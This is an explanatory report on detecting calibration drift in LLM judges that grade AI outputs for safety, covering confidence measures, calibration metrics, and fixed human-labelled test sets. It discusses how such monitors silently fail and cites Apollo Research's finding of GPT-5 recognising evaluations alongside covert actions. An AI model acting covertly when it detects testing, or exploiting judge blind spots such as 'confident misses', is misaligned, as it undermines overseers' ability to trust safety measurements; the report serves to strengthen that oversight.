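# Detecting calibration drift in LLM judges during long-running safety evaluations

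## What it means for an LLM judge to drift

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that reads and writes text, and an LLM judge is one that grades another AI system's writing. Safety evaluations rely on LLM judges because there is far too much output for people to read. A developer may want to check tens of thousands of chatbot replies for harms such as helping someone build a weapon or encouraging self-harm. The share that the judge marks as harmful often appears in a published document as a safety figure.

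Judge drift is any change over time in how a judge's verdicts, scores or confidence relate to the labels that people give the same outputs. Calibration drift is one form of it, in which a given confidence or score no longer means what it did at the start. Suppose that 90% of the verdicts a judge gives with 90% confidence are right in January, but only 70% are right in June. Because the judge still reports 90% confidence, a team that sends only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would miss three times as many of these mistakes.

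### The judge as a measuring instrument

The target system is the model or product whose safety is being evaluated. Software inserts one of its outputs into a prompt that defines "harmful" and specifies the form of the answer. The software then sends the prompt to a judging model, usually through an endpoint, which is the address where a provider hosts the model, generally under a fixed name. A program called a parser extracts a verdict of harmful or harmless from the model's reply. The verdict often comes with a confidence, the probability attached to it. Evaluators read the confidence from the model's token probabilities, ask the model to state it in words, or estimate it by running the judge several times and counting how often it gives each verdict.

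All of these components are part of the judge, including routine ones such as the parser. For example, a parser that searches the reply for the word "harmful" works until a new model version writes "not harmful" where the old one wrote "harmless". From then on, the parser records harmless outputs as harmful.

For this reason, a model name alone doesn't adequately describe a judge. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose a documentation form with 45 questions. It covers the model's family, size, version, settings and date of access, the components of the prompt, and how the final score is derived from the reply. The date of access matters for hosted models because a provider can replace the model served under the same name. Two other questions are directly relevant to drift: whether the evaluators changed their criteria after tuning the judge, and how they plan to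 maintain or retire an ongoing evaluation.

In measurement theory, an instrument such as an LLM judge is reliable if it gives steady readings and valid if those readings track what it is meant to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested the two separately on seven judges. They made edits that left the relevant property of a text unchanged, where a good judge should keep its verdict, and minimal edits that changed the property, where it should switch. Judges that did well on steadiness, at 0.945, scored only 0.319 on responsiveness. So a judge that repeats its January verdicts in June has shown that it is stable, but those verdicts may never have tracked the property it was meant to judge.

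Checking one judge against another does not help much either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in LLM evaluation, warns that models grading other models can become consistent with each other while moving away from human judgment, because they amplify a shared preference, such as one for fluency over accuracy. This is why the definition of judge drift refers to human labels.

### Evaluations that run for months

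For the purpose of studying drift, an evaluation is long-running when someone compares its results from different months. This happens when a developer reruns a benchmark at each release, when red-teamers (people or programs that attack a model to find its failures) keep working between releases, and when a monitor grades a deployed product's traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, has all three. It compares the model's results on the company's Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations representative of real use, with those of earlier models. It describes new rounds of automated red-teaming and regression tests against jailbreaks from previous testing periods. OpenAI also monitors the benchmark categories after launch and runs a separate monitor for misaligned behaviour whenever the deployed model uses tools.

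According to the card, policies, graders and datasets evolve, so scores from earlier cards that its table does not repeat are generally not comparable with the new ones. Nineteen days after the card came out, OpenAI added a note that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and put GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Disclosing the update was good practice, and the update shows that safety scores can go out of date within weeks even when nobody has done anything wrong.

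### Three meanings of "calibration"

People who work on LLM judges use "calibration" for at least three properties, and a judge can lose one while keeping the others.

By calibration, statisticians mostly mean that confidence matches accuracy. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defines it as agreement between the risks a model estimates and the proportion of events that occur. A calibrated judge is right on 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence. The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of verdicts with similar confidence.

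In work on correcting judge-based results, "calibration" tends to mean estimating the judge's error rates against human labels, which doesn't require the judge to report a confidence. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a "calibration dataset" of items that both people and the judge have graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the term the same way when it advises reporting the size of the calibration set and whether several models share it. Such a dataset provides estimates of two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful outputs that the judge calls harmful, and one minus this is the false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the judge calls harmful. Lee and colleagues count a "correct" answer as the positive case, but in a safety evaluation it is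 more natural for "positive" to mean harmful, and the algebra is the same.

The last meaning of drift is a shift in the whole scoring scale. A judge that grades from 0 to 1 can start to score all outputs higher or lower by about the same amount. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the judge and found that scores rose by 0.03 to 0.07, with shifts of similar size on two datasets. If no output scores close to the cutoff between harmless and harmful, a shift like this changes every score without changing any verdicts.

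A judge's calibration can also drift while its error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and that prevalence, the true share of harmful outputs among those judged, is 10%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 45, so about 67% of its positive verdicts are right. If the target system then improves and prevalence drops to 2%, the judge correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 49, so only about 27% of its positive verdicts are right. If the judge attached 67% confidence to its positive verdicts throughout, that confidence would be accurate at first and much too high after the drop.

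The terms are clearest when "calibration" refers only to the match between confidence and accuracy, and error rates and scale position keep their own names. Calibration drift then covers any shift in what a confidence or score means, and judge drift also includes changes in the plain verdicts.

### Where the term comes from

The term "calibration drift" predates LLM judges and comes from medicine, where clinical prediction models estimate a patient's risk from their characteristics. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) use it to mean that predicted and observed event rates agree less closely as patients, disease prevalence and health policies change. They cite a 2017 paper by Davis and colleagues for the term.

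Davis and colleagues built models of acute kidney injury in hospital using patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tracked the models' performance up to 2012. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the ranking of patients stayed fairly stable. The c-statistic, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who later has the event than to one who does not, remained around 0.75. But the models increasingly overestimated the risks, while the true incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

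The calibration of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted more. In a dataset of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk at the start, in 2001, was 5.6%, while observed mortality was 4.1%. By 2011, predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and observed mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The c-statistic showed no systematic decline.

A change in baseline risk alone can produce this pattern. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated drift by changing only the baseline risk common to all patients, so that yearly event rates fell from 5% to 2% or rose to 8%. An old model can still rank patients correctly, because the ranking depends on their individual risk factors, while getting every absolute risk wrong. Similarly, a judge can pass a test of whether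 it still ranks worse outputs above milder ones even though its confidence is no longer calibrated.

The analogy is imperfect, mostly in ways that make the judge's case harder. EuroSCORE was a fixed formula, so any change had to come from the world around it, whereas a hosted judge can itself change. Hospitals also eventually learn whether a patient survived, but a judge's verdict has no outcome to check it against unless someone pays a person to label the output.

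### Four sources of drift

A provider may release a new version of the judge model behind the same endpoint, or change how it runs the old one. Li describes unannounced version changes as an ordinary risk of using a judge through a third-party API.

The evaluators can change the prompt or the parser, often for good reasons. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes one such change. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had used a model-based grader to find signs that GPT-5 recognised it was being evaluated. After OpenAI published the card, Apollo rewrote the grader's prompt to target this awareness more precisely. With the improved graders, Apollo found that a correlation between awareness and covert actions reflected differences between test environments, and that most single environments showed no significant correlation. The regrade was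 part of the reason the interpretation of this safety finding changed after publication, but it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the new prompt and how much from splitting the results by environment.

The inputs can change while the judge stays the same. Users bring up new topics, attackers find new tricks, and a successor with a different style replaces the target system. If a judge's error rates were measured on one kind of text, they may be quite different on another.

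Finally, the human standard can change. If a company tightens its policy on medical advice in April, labels from March and May follow different policies, and a judge that still matches the March labels is now wrong. The standard can also change when new people do the labelling, even if the policy stays the same. Chehbouni and colleagues point to research in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with annotators who were not.

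Authors disagree about which of these count as judge drift. Li uses the term to mean that the judge has changed. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use it for a fixed judge that agrees less with the intended human policy as the stream of cases changes. Confusing the two meanings leads to wrong conclusions about remedies. An anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled outputs that the judge grades again at intervals, can reveal a changed judge, but it misses an unchanged judge's failures on new cases because it contains none of those cases.

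### Why drift is silent

A drifted judge produces no error message. Every output still gets a well-formed verdict, and the dashboard still shows a percentage. That percentage is the flagged share, which mixes the behaviour of the target system with the behaviour of the judge:

flagged share = (true-positive rate × prevalence) + (false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The first term counts harmful outputs that the judge catches, and the second counts harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Lee and colleagues derive the same identity from the law of total probability. The identity has three unknowns on the right and one observed number on the left, so many combinations of the unknowns produce the same observed number.

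| Situation | Prevalence | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Flagged share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10% | 90% | 5% | 13.5% |
| Judge misses more harm | 10% | 70% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Target really is safer | 7.6% | 90% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Judge misses more, target more harmful | 13.1% | 70% | 5% | 13.5% |
| Judge worse in both directions | 10% | 70% | 7.2% | 13.5% |

When the judge's true-positive rate falls from 90% to 70%, the flagged share drops from 13.5% to 11.5%, which makes the target look safer. In 1,000 outputs with 100 harmful ones, the judge now misses 30 harmful outputs instead of 10. In the last two rows, the flagged share does not change, even though the target has become more harmful in one and both of the judge's error rates have worsened in the other.

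In the second row, the drifted judge's flagged share of 11.5% is closer to the true prevalence of 10% than the original 13.5%, because its additional misses offset more of the false positives. A flagged share that agrees with a human estimate of prevalence is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are sound.

The signal shrinks further when harm is rare, as one hopes it is in a deployed product, because a change in the true-positive rate is multiplied by the prevalence before it affects the flagged share. At a prevalence of 1%, the same fall from 90% to 70% moves the flagged share only from 5.85% to 5.65%, whereas a one-point rise in the false-positive rate would add almost a point. The chart therefore barely changes when the judge misses more harm, though it is sensitive to additional false alarms. Even the two-point drop at 10% prevalence is easy to overlook, because chance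 alone produces a difference at least that large between two batches of 1,000 outputs each about one time in six.

Li's setting is product quality, where a falling score triggers an alert to an engineer. The engineer must decide whether the product or the judge is at fault, and risks either rolling back a healthy product or dismissing a real regression. In a safety evaluation, a falling share of flagged outputs is good news, so a team also has less reason to look for the cause.

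## Measuring how well a judge's confidence matches its accuracy

To detect drift in a judge's calibration, you need to know what its calibration was at the start. Measuring it requires human labels for a sample of verdicts and the judge's confidence in each verdict. The labels cost more, but the confidence causes more confusion because the three ways of getting it from the same judge can give very different values.

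### Token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one it computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. If the judge has to answer "harmful" or "harmless", software can read the logits of those two words at the point where the verdict appears and turn them into a probability:

p(harmful) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

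Here a is the logit of "harmful" and b is the logit of "harmless". *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to guard models, which are LLM judges trained specifically to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. The confidence in the verdict is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

The formula ignores every token except the two labels and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. A judge that gives "harmful" a probability of 60% and "harmless" 20% ends up with p = 75%. So does a judge that gives them 3% and 1% because it was about to refuse to grade the text. The two labels' total probability before rescaling is worth logging, since a drop suggests that the judge no longer follows its answer format.

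Token probabilities cost nothing extra when the provider returns them, but many providers don't. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return probabilities for up to twenty tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google stopped offering them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. An evaluation that switched its judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro would lose this measure.

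They also carry little information when the judge reasons before it answers, because the reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the judge outputs the label. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores sat at zero or one, which left no room to choose a stricter threshold. When the guard could flag only 1% of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its true-positive rate. The choice of label tokens can also change the verdicts. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", and the small open model OLMo-2-7B went from flagging 3% of the harmless items on a benchmark of moral judgments to flagging 73%.

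The simplest alternative is to ask the judge for a percentage. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens to the reply. But models tend to favour a few round numbers, and the answer depends on how the prompt is worded. Hsiao's prompt warned judges that they had been overconfident in past evaluations and asked them to argue for both answers before deciding. Calibration error fell for all ten judges, by 1.8 to 6.8 percentage points, and the warning accounted for nearly all of the drop. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, changed by less than three points. A prompt edit that barely changes the verdicts can therefore change how often the judge is right when it states 90% confidence. Retraining can also change calibration. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to describe themselves consistently, cites two studies in which calibration got worse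 after reinforcement learning.

Running a judge several times on the same item and counting how many verdicts agree gives an estimate of its confidence without access to the model's internals. However, ten runs cost ten times as much as one and measure confidence only in steps of ten percentage points. The method is useless if the endpoint returns the same reply every time.

More seriously, consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled repeated votes from the same judge on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately tricky pairs of answers. For Qwen3 models, the correlation between the errors of different runs was 0.94 to 0.97. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on only 46% of pairs, yet a correlation that high implies that two of its runs give the same verdict at least 97% of the time. A majority vote of five runs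 raised its accuracy to 48%. The correlation was lower for MiniMax models, at 0.66 to 0.71, so agreement between runs may be more informative for some judges than for others.

### How the three methods compare

Hu's comparison is the most relevant to safety evaluations. Six open general-purpose models judged about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Each model gave a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10, and Hu also recorded the token probabilities of the verdicts. For every model, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than token probabilities.

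*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) also reports overconfidence, in 490 comparisons between two answers. Where the judge's token probabilities favoured an answer with 98% confidence on average, that answer won 61% of the time. Where the judge's stated probability averaged 88%, the favoured answer won 76% of the time.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested all three methods on 350 pairs of answers, each with one objectively correct answer. For GPT-4.1, stated confidence did best, and ten repeated runs did no better than token probabilities. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, stated confidence did worst. Several judges scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute scores.

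| Judge | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Repeated runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six open models (Hu) | 12.6–36.8% | 4.0–18.9% | no ECE reported |
| Judge of answer pairs (*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*) | 27% | 12% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 (Tian and colleagues) | 34.5% | 26.4% | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Tian and colleagues) | 6.8% | about 12% | 7.2% |

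All entries are ECE except those for answer pairs, which are plain averages of the gaps across five groups.

Stated confidence seems to be the better default for reading a confidence as a probability, but token probabilities seem better for sorting verdicts for human review. Hu ranked the verdicts by confidence and measured the errors that remained among the most confident ones. Token probabilities gave the best ranking for all six models, and agreement between five runs was weaker. A token probability of 0.999 may be far too high as a probability, but the verdict may still be more likely to be correct than one with a token probability of 0.98. A ten-point scale would give both verdicts the same score.

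For detecting drift, the choice of method matters less than using the same one throughout. In Hu's data, the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on the same verdicts is 36.8% when measured from token probabilities and 18.9% when measured from stated confidence. A team that switched from the first to the second mid-evaluation would see the judge's calibration error roughly halve even though the judge had not changed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that every calibration study state which signal it tests.

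### Metrics, and the drift each one misses

Evaluators usually visualize calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, then plot each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis against its accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident judge's points lie below it.

ECE reduces the diagram to one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the verdicts:

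ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a judge gives 80 of 100 verdicts with 0.95 confidence and gets 68 of them right. Its accuracy on those verdicts is 0.85, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It gives the other 20 with 0.65 confidence and gets 13 right, an accuracy of 0.65, so there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its share of the verdicts gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

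A low ECE doesn't mean that the confidence is useful. If the same judge reported 0.81 on every verdict, its ECE would be zero, because 81 of the 100 are right, but the confidence would no longer help identify the 19 that are wrong. The Brier score also reflects how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. The score is 0.156 for the original judge, 0.154 for the judge that always reports 0.81, and 0.148 for one that reports 0.85 for one group and 0.65 for the other.

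The Brier score and log loss are both proper scores, meaning that their expected values are best when the reported probabilities equal the true ones. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same average ECE for two guard models, 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 12.6% for NemoGuard. Their log losses are 1.69 and 0.50, which suggests that Llama Guard 4 makes some of its mistakes with extreme confidence.

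None of these numbers gives the direction of the error. For that, clinical statisticians fit a logistic regression of the true outcome on the model's prediction, and the same works for a judge:

log-odds that humans label the output harmful = intercept + slope × log-odds of the judge's p(harmful)

A calibrated judge has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the judge's probabilities are too extreme, while a negative intercept with a slope near 1 means that they overstate harm throughout. Hu used temperature scaling, which divides each model's log-odds by the constant that calibrates them best, and the constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. If the intercept stays at zero, the slope is the reciprocal of this constant, which implies slopes between 0.11 and 0.37, far below 1. A probability of exactly zero or one has infinite log-odds, so evaluators have to cap the scores of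 a judge as polarised as the reasoning guard above, and the slope then depends on the cap.

The metrics react differently to the same change. The table assumes a judge that was calibrated at the start.

| What changes | ECE | Brier score | Intercept | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities become more extreme, verdicts stay the same | rises | rises | stays near 0 | falls below 1 |
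| All probabilities of harm shift upwards | may not move | rises | falls below 0 | stays near 1 |
| Judge separates harmful from harmless less well, and confidence falls to match | stays near 0 | rises | stays near 0 | stays near 1 |
| Harm becomes rarer, judge stays the same | rises | usually falls | falls below 0 | stays near 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss an upward shift in a judge's estimated probability of harm because evaluators usually bin verdicts by confidence. The shift makes "harmful" verdicts overconfident and "harmless" verdicts underconfident, and these errors can cancel out within a bin. Binning by the probability of harm avoids this.

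The last row describes the earlier example in which prevalence dropped from 10% to 2%. The intercept falls by 1.7, the change in the log-odds of prevalence, so positive verdicts given with 67% confidence are now correct only 27% of the time. The Brier score improves from 0.040 to 0.026 because most outputs are now easy harmless ones. ECE rises only to about 0.035 because positive verdicts make up just 7% of the total. A team that watched the Brier score or ECE alone could overlook a 40-point error in the verdicts that matter most, so it is worth checking positive and negative verdicts separately.

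A judge can be well calibrated overall and still be dangerous. With token probabilities as the measure of confidence, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, at 12.7%, but it missed 54% of the harmful content.

### Why small samples make ECE too high

ECE can also overstate miscalibration when human labels are scarce. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives all its verdicts with confidence near 0.9, and a team labels 200 of them and sorts them into ten equal bins. Each bin holds 20 verdicts, of which 18 should be right. By chance, some bins will have 16 right and others 20, and the observed accuracy will typically differ from 0.9 by about 0.05. Because ECE takes absolute values, a bin that is five points too high doesn't offset one that is five points too low. The judge's measured ECE is therefore about 0.05 on average, although its true value is zero.

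The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per bin. With 2,000 labels in the same ten bins, it is about 0.017. A change in sample size can therefore look like drift. If a team measures the judge with 2,000 labels at launch and then with 200 every month, a perfectly calibrated judge that hasn't changed would seem to have lost three points of calibration by the first check.

The same bias also hides real drift. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85% while confidence stays at 0.9, the true ECE rises from 0 to 0.05. With 200 labels, the average measured ECE rises only from about 0.05 to 0.07, which is less than the chance variation between two such samples.

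Several remedies help:

- Simulate the calibrated case. Keep the judge's actual confidences, mark each verdict right or wrong at random with exactly that probability, and compute the ECE. A few thousand repetitions show what chance alone produces, and an observed ECE above 95% of them is evidence of miscalibration. The ordinary bootstrap, which redraws the labelled verdicts with replacement, is good for showing uncertainty but does not remove the bias.
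- Use fewer bins. Five bins of 40 bring the bias down to about 0.04, at the price of hiding more gaps inside each bin.
- Use scores that need no bins. The Brier score and log loss have no such bias, and neither does the plain difference between average confidence and accuracy, which would show the whole five-point fall on average.
- Test the intercept and slope against 0 and 1. With 200 labels and 90% accuracy there are only about 20 errors to fit, so the estimates will be rough.

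Pooling also helps limit this bias, which is partly why Hu combined the seven benchmarks before computing ECE. Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 12.6%, and resampling the items 2,000 times gave a 95% interval from 11.0% to 14.5%. Even with about 1,400 labels, a change of one or two points could be noise.

### What studies of guard models and newer judges found

In the main early study of calibration in safety judges, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks. None was well calibrated on average. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for classifying users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for classifying responses, at 11.4%. Several models had most of their confidences between 90% and 100%.

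WildGuard reached an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9% on prompts that attackers had written to get past a model's safeguards. (F1 combines the share of harmful items a judge catches with the share of flagged items that are harmful.) The two figures are hard to reconcile. If both describe the same prompts, an F1 of 92.8% caps the share of wrong verdicts at about 13%, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than that share. More than 20 points of the ECE would have to come from correct verdicts with too little confidence, which doesn't fit the general finding that guards are overconfident. A difference in how Liu and colleagues computed the two numbers could also explain the gap. The result is a good reason to measure calibration separately from F1, but it is weak evidence of how overconfident WildGuard is.

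Liu and colleagues then grouped the responses to such attacks by the model that wrote them. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from Qwen and 37.3% on those from Koala. The original Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on Llama 2 to 49.4% on Solar. Some of this spread must be small-sample noise, since the ten groups came from a single dataset, but noise probably doesn't explain a fourfold difference. A new target system can therefore be enough to change a judge's calibration.

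Newer guard models are not clearly better calibrated. Lek and colleagues tested thirteen guards on seven benchmarks and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.7% for Llama Guard 4, compared with 9.5% for its predecessor, Llama Guard 3, and 13.8% for the largest version of Qwen3Guard. The best result, 8.75%, came from their own guard, which compares how well "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports an ECE of 4.3% for its own guard, which outputs a probability without any reasoning. These last two results deserve some caution because they come from the guards' developers, but both suggest that design matters more than release date.

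Comparing ECE between papers is risky. WildGuard's ECE on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark is 33.8% in the study by Liu and colleagues but 20.6% in the one by Lek and colleagues. On ToxicChat, the figures are 19.8% and 8.0%. Differences in prompt templates, data preparation or binning could explain the gaps. A team should therefore measure its own baseline rather than rely on a published ECE, and freeze its measurement code along with the judge.

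Hsiao provides the best recent evidence on general-purpose proprietary judges, although the task was to check whether a source supported a text's claims. With a standard prompt for stated confidence, calibration error averaged about 11% for both the five older models and the five newer ones, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later models have since replaced these and may be calibrated differently as safety judges.

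A confidence threshold set on one kind of input may also fail on another. In *UniGuard* (2026), a guard trained without a calibration objective had unstable confidences across input formats, such as transcripts of AI agents. A rule that sent low-confidence cases to a reviewer would have sent most cases, and the guard looked accurate on the rest only because they were easy.

Reviewers can see when a judge sends them too many outputs, but they never see what *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) calls a "confident miss", a harmful response that the judge passes as safe with confidence above the review threshold. Average confidence may not reveal these failures. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), a jailbreak classifier's average confidence on each of twelve target models correlated only weakly (0.31) with its agreement with re-checked labels. Twelve models are too few to rule out a stronger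 link, but agreement was clearly lowest on the models that attackers broke most often. Counting confident misses requires people to label some of the outputs that the judge was sure were harmless.

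## Building a fixed set of human-labelled test items

To compare a judge in June with the same judge in January, a team needs test material that stays the same, which an anchor set provides. Li points out that because the set's outputs and human labels never change, any change in the results must come from the judge or from random variation between runs. Li also requires the team to draw the items before monitoring starts and to keep them out of all other calibration.

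The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect candidate outputs from all the target systems in the evaluation, and sort them by harm type, target system, attack type and difficulty.
2. Draw items from every group, including harmless outputs that look harmful.
3. Have at least three people label each item independently under a written, dated policy, and keep every individual label.
4. Freeze the outputs, labels and policy together as one numbered version.
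5. Keep the set away from training data and from the examples used to tune the judge's prompt.
6. Run the judge on the whole set several times, and save its raw replies and confidences with its full configuration: model version, settings, prompt, parser and date.

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), a one-off benchmark of research misconduct, used most of the sampling and labelling steps that a fixed test set needs. It has 270 scenarios, each with four misconduct requests ranging from very overt to very covert, plus a benign request on the same subject. Sixteen target models produced 21,600 responses, and three people labelled a stratified sample of 1,000. Their agreement was 0.878 by Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Stratifying by overtness matters because the models refused 79% of the most overt requests but only 28% of the most covert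 ones.

One of the two judges, Claude Opus 4.7, completed only 95.5% of its gradings, compared with 99.5% for GPT-5.5. The baseline should also include missing verdicts, because if a judge starts refusing to grade the most disturbing items, its true-positive rate on the rest can look unchanged.

The fifth step is the easiest to violate by accident. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on skills tests, notes that professional standards require testers to protect test content because exposure changes what scores mean. If an engineer edits the judge's prompt until the judge grades the anchors correctly, its results on the anchors will improve even if it is no better at grading anything else. Prompt tuning therefore needs a separate set of labelled examples.

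### Which items can reveal drift

Suppose a judge becomes more lenient, and its log-odds of "harmful" fall by 0.5 on every output. The probability of "harmful" drops from 99% to 98% on an obvious case, which leaves the verdict unchanged, but from 55% to 43% on a borderline case, which flips it. A test set of obvious cases would therefore show a steady true-positive rate despite the drift.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence, although it uses "anchor" differently, to mean a reference model whose answers a judge compares with those of every other model. The paper tested 22 models as anchors on 750 prompts and compared each resulting ranking with one based on all possible pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.957 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, and 0.818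 when it was o3, the strongest. On about 500 of the prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons gave no information about how the others ranked. Depending on the judge, a bad choice of anchor lowered the correlation with human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31, at least as much as replacing the best judge with the worst.

The experiment was about ranking models, so it doesn't directly test how to design a labelled set. But the statistical point also applies here, because an item that gets the same verdict from every plausible judge can't help tell the judges apart. To find useful items, the team can run a pilot, grading candidate items with two or three different models or with reworded prompts, and favour those on which the verdicts differ. The set should also include some obvious cases, because a wrong verdict on one is a clear sign of a gross failure such as a broken parser.

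People also disagree about borderline cases. If two of three labellers call an output harmful, a judge that changes its verdict to "harmless" may have got worse or may now match a reasonable minority view. Disputed items are still useful, because detecting a change only requires comparing the judge's new verdict with its old one. The label is needed only to decide whether the change was for the worse. A sensible compromise is to group disputed items separately, track changes in their verdicts, and leave them out of the error rates.

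The set needs harmless items as much as harmful ones. A judge that flags everything gets a perfect score on harmful items alone, so they can't show a rising false-positive rate. The most useful harmless items, like the benign requests in *SciIntBench*, resemble harmful ones.

A set designed this way is good at detecting drift but poor at estimating how much the published safety figure has moved. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used 48 research proposals as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 natural. When Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3 as the judge, it scored the anchors 0.30 standard deviations more strictly. On 220 other proposals, chosen without regard to their flaws, the shift was only 0.11, and its confidence interval included zero.

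### How many items

Suppose a team wants to notice when a judge's true-positive rate falls from 90% to 80%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm (two-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If the team labels a fresh sample of harmful outputs each time, the number it needs in each sample is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

where p = 0.9, q = 0.8 and m is their average, 0.85. The result is 199 harmful outputs per sample, or 398 for the two.

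Regrading the same items is more efficient, because an item that was hard in January is still hard in June and its difficulty cancels out. The appropriate test is McNemar's, which ignores every item whose verdict stayed the same. Let b be the share of harmful items that the judge used to catch and now misses, and c the share that it used to miss and now catches. The fall in the true-positive rate is b − c, and the number of items needed is

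n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

All four rows below describe the same fall, from 90% to 80%:

| Caught before, missed now (b) | Missed before, caught now (c) | Harmful items needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0% | 77 |
| 12% | 2% | 108 |
| 15% | 5% | 155 |
| 18% | 8% | 202 |

In the last row, the two rounds of verdicts are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of items needed per round. The team still labels 202 outputs instead of 398, because it uses each label twice.

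The saving depends on how lopsided the changes are. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a one-sided sign test, which also counts only informative comparisons, needs 617 of them to detect a 55–45 split but only 23 to detect a 75–25 split. When very few verdicts change, the formula becomes unreliable and it is better to use an exact test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. Reaching the 5% level on this test takes at least six changes, all in the same direction if there are only six.

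Harmless items need a separate calculation. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 10% takes 435 items in each of two independent samples. If the judge grades the same items twice, newly flagging 6% and newly clearing 1%, about 218 items are enough. A set of roughly 110 harmful and 220 harmless items can therefore detect both this rise and the change in harmful items. At three labels per item, the set needs about 1,000 labels.

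This is enough for the overall rates but not for each harm type. With only 20 harmful items on self-harm, for example, the judge would have to miss six that it used to catch, a 30-point fall in its detection rate, before the exact test raised an alarm. Teams that care about a particular category should include around 100 harmful items from it.

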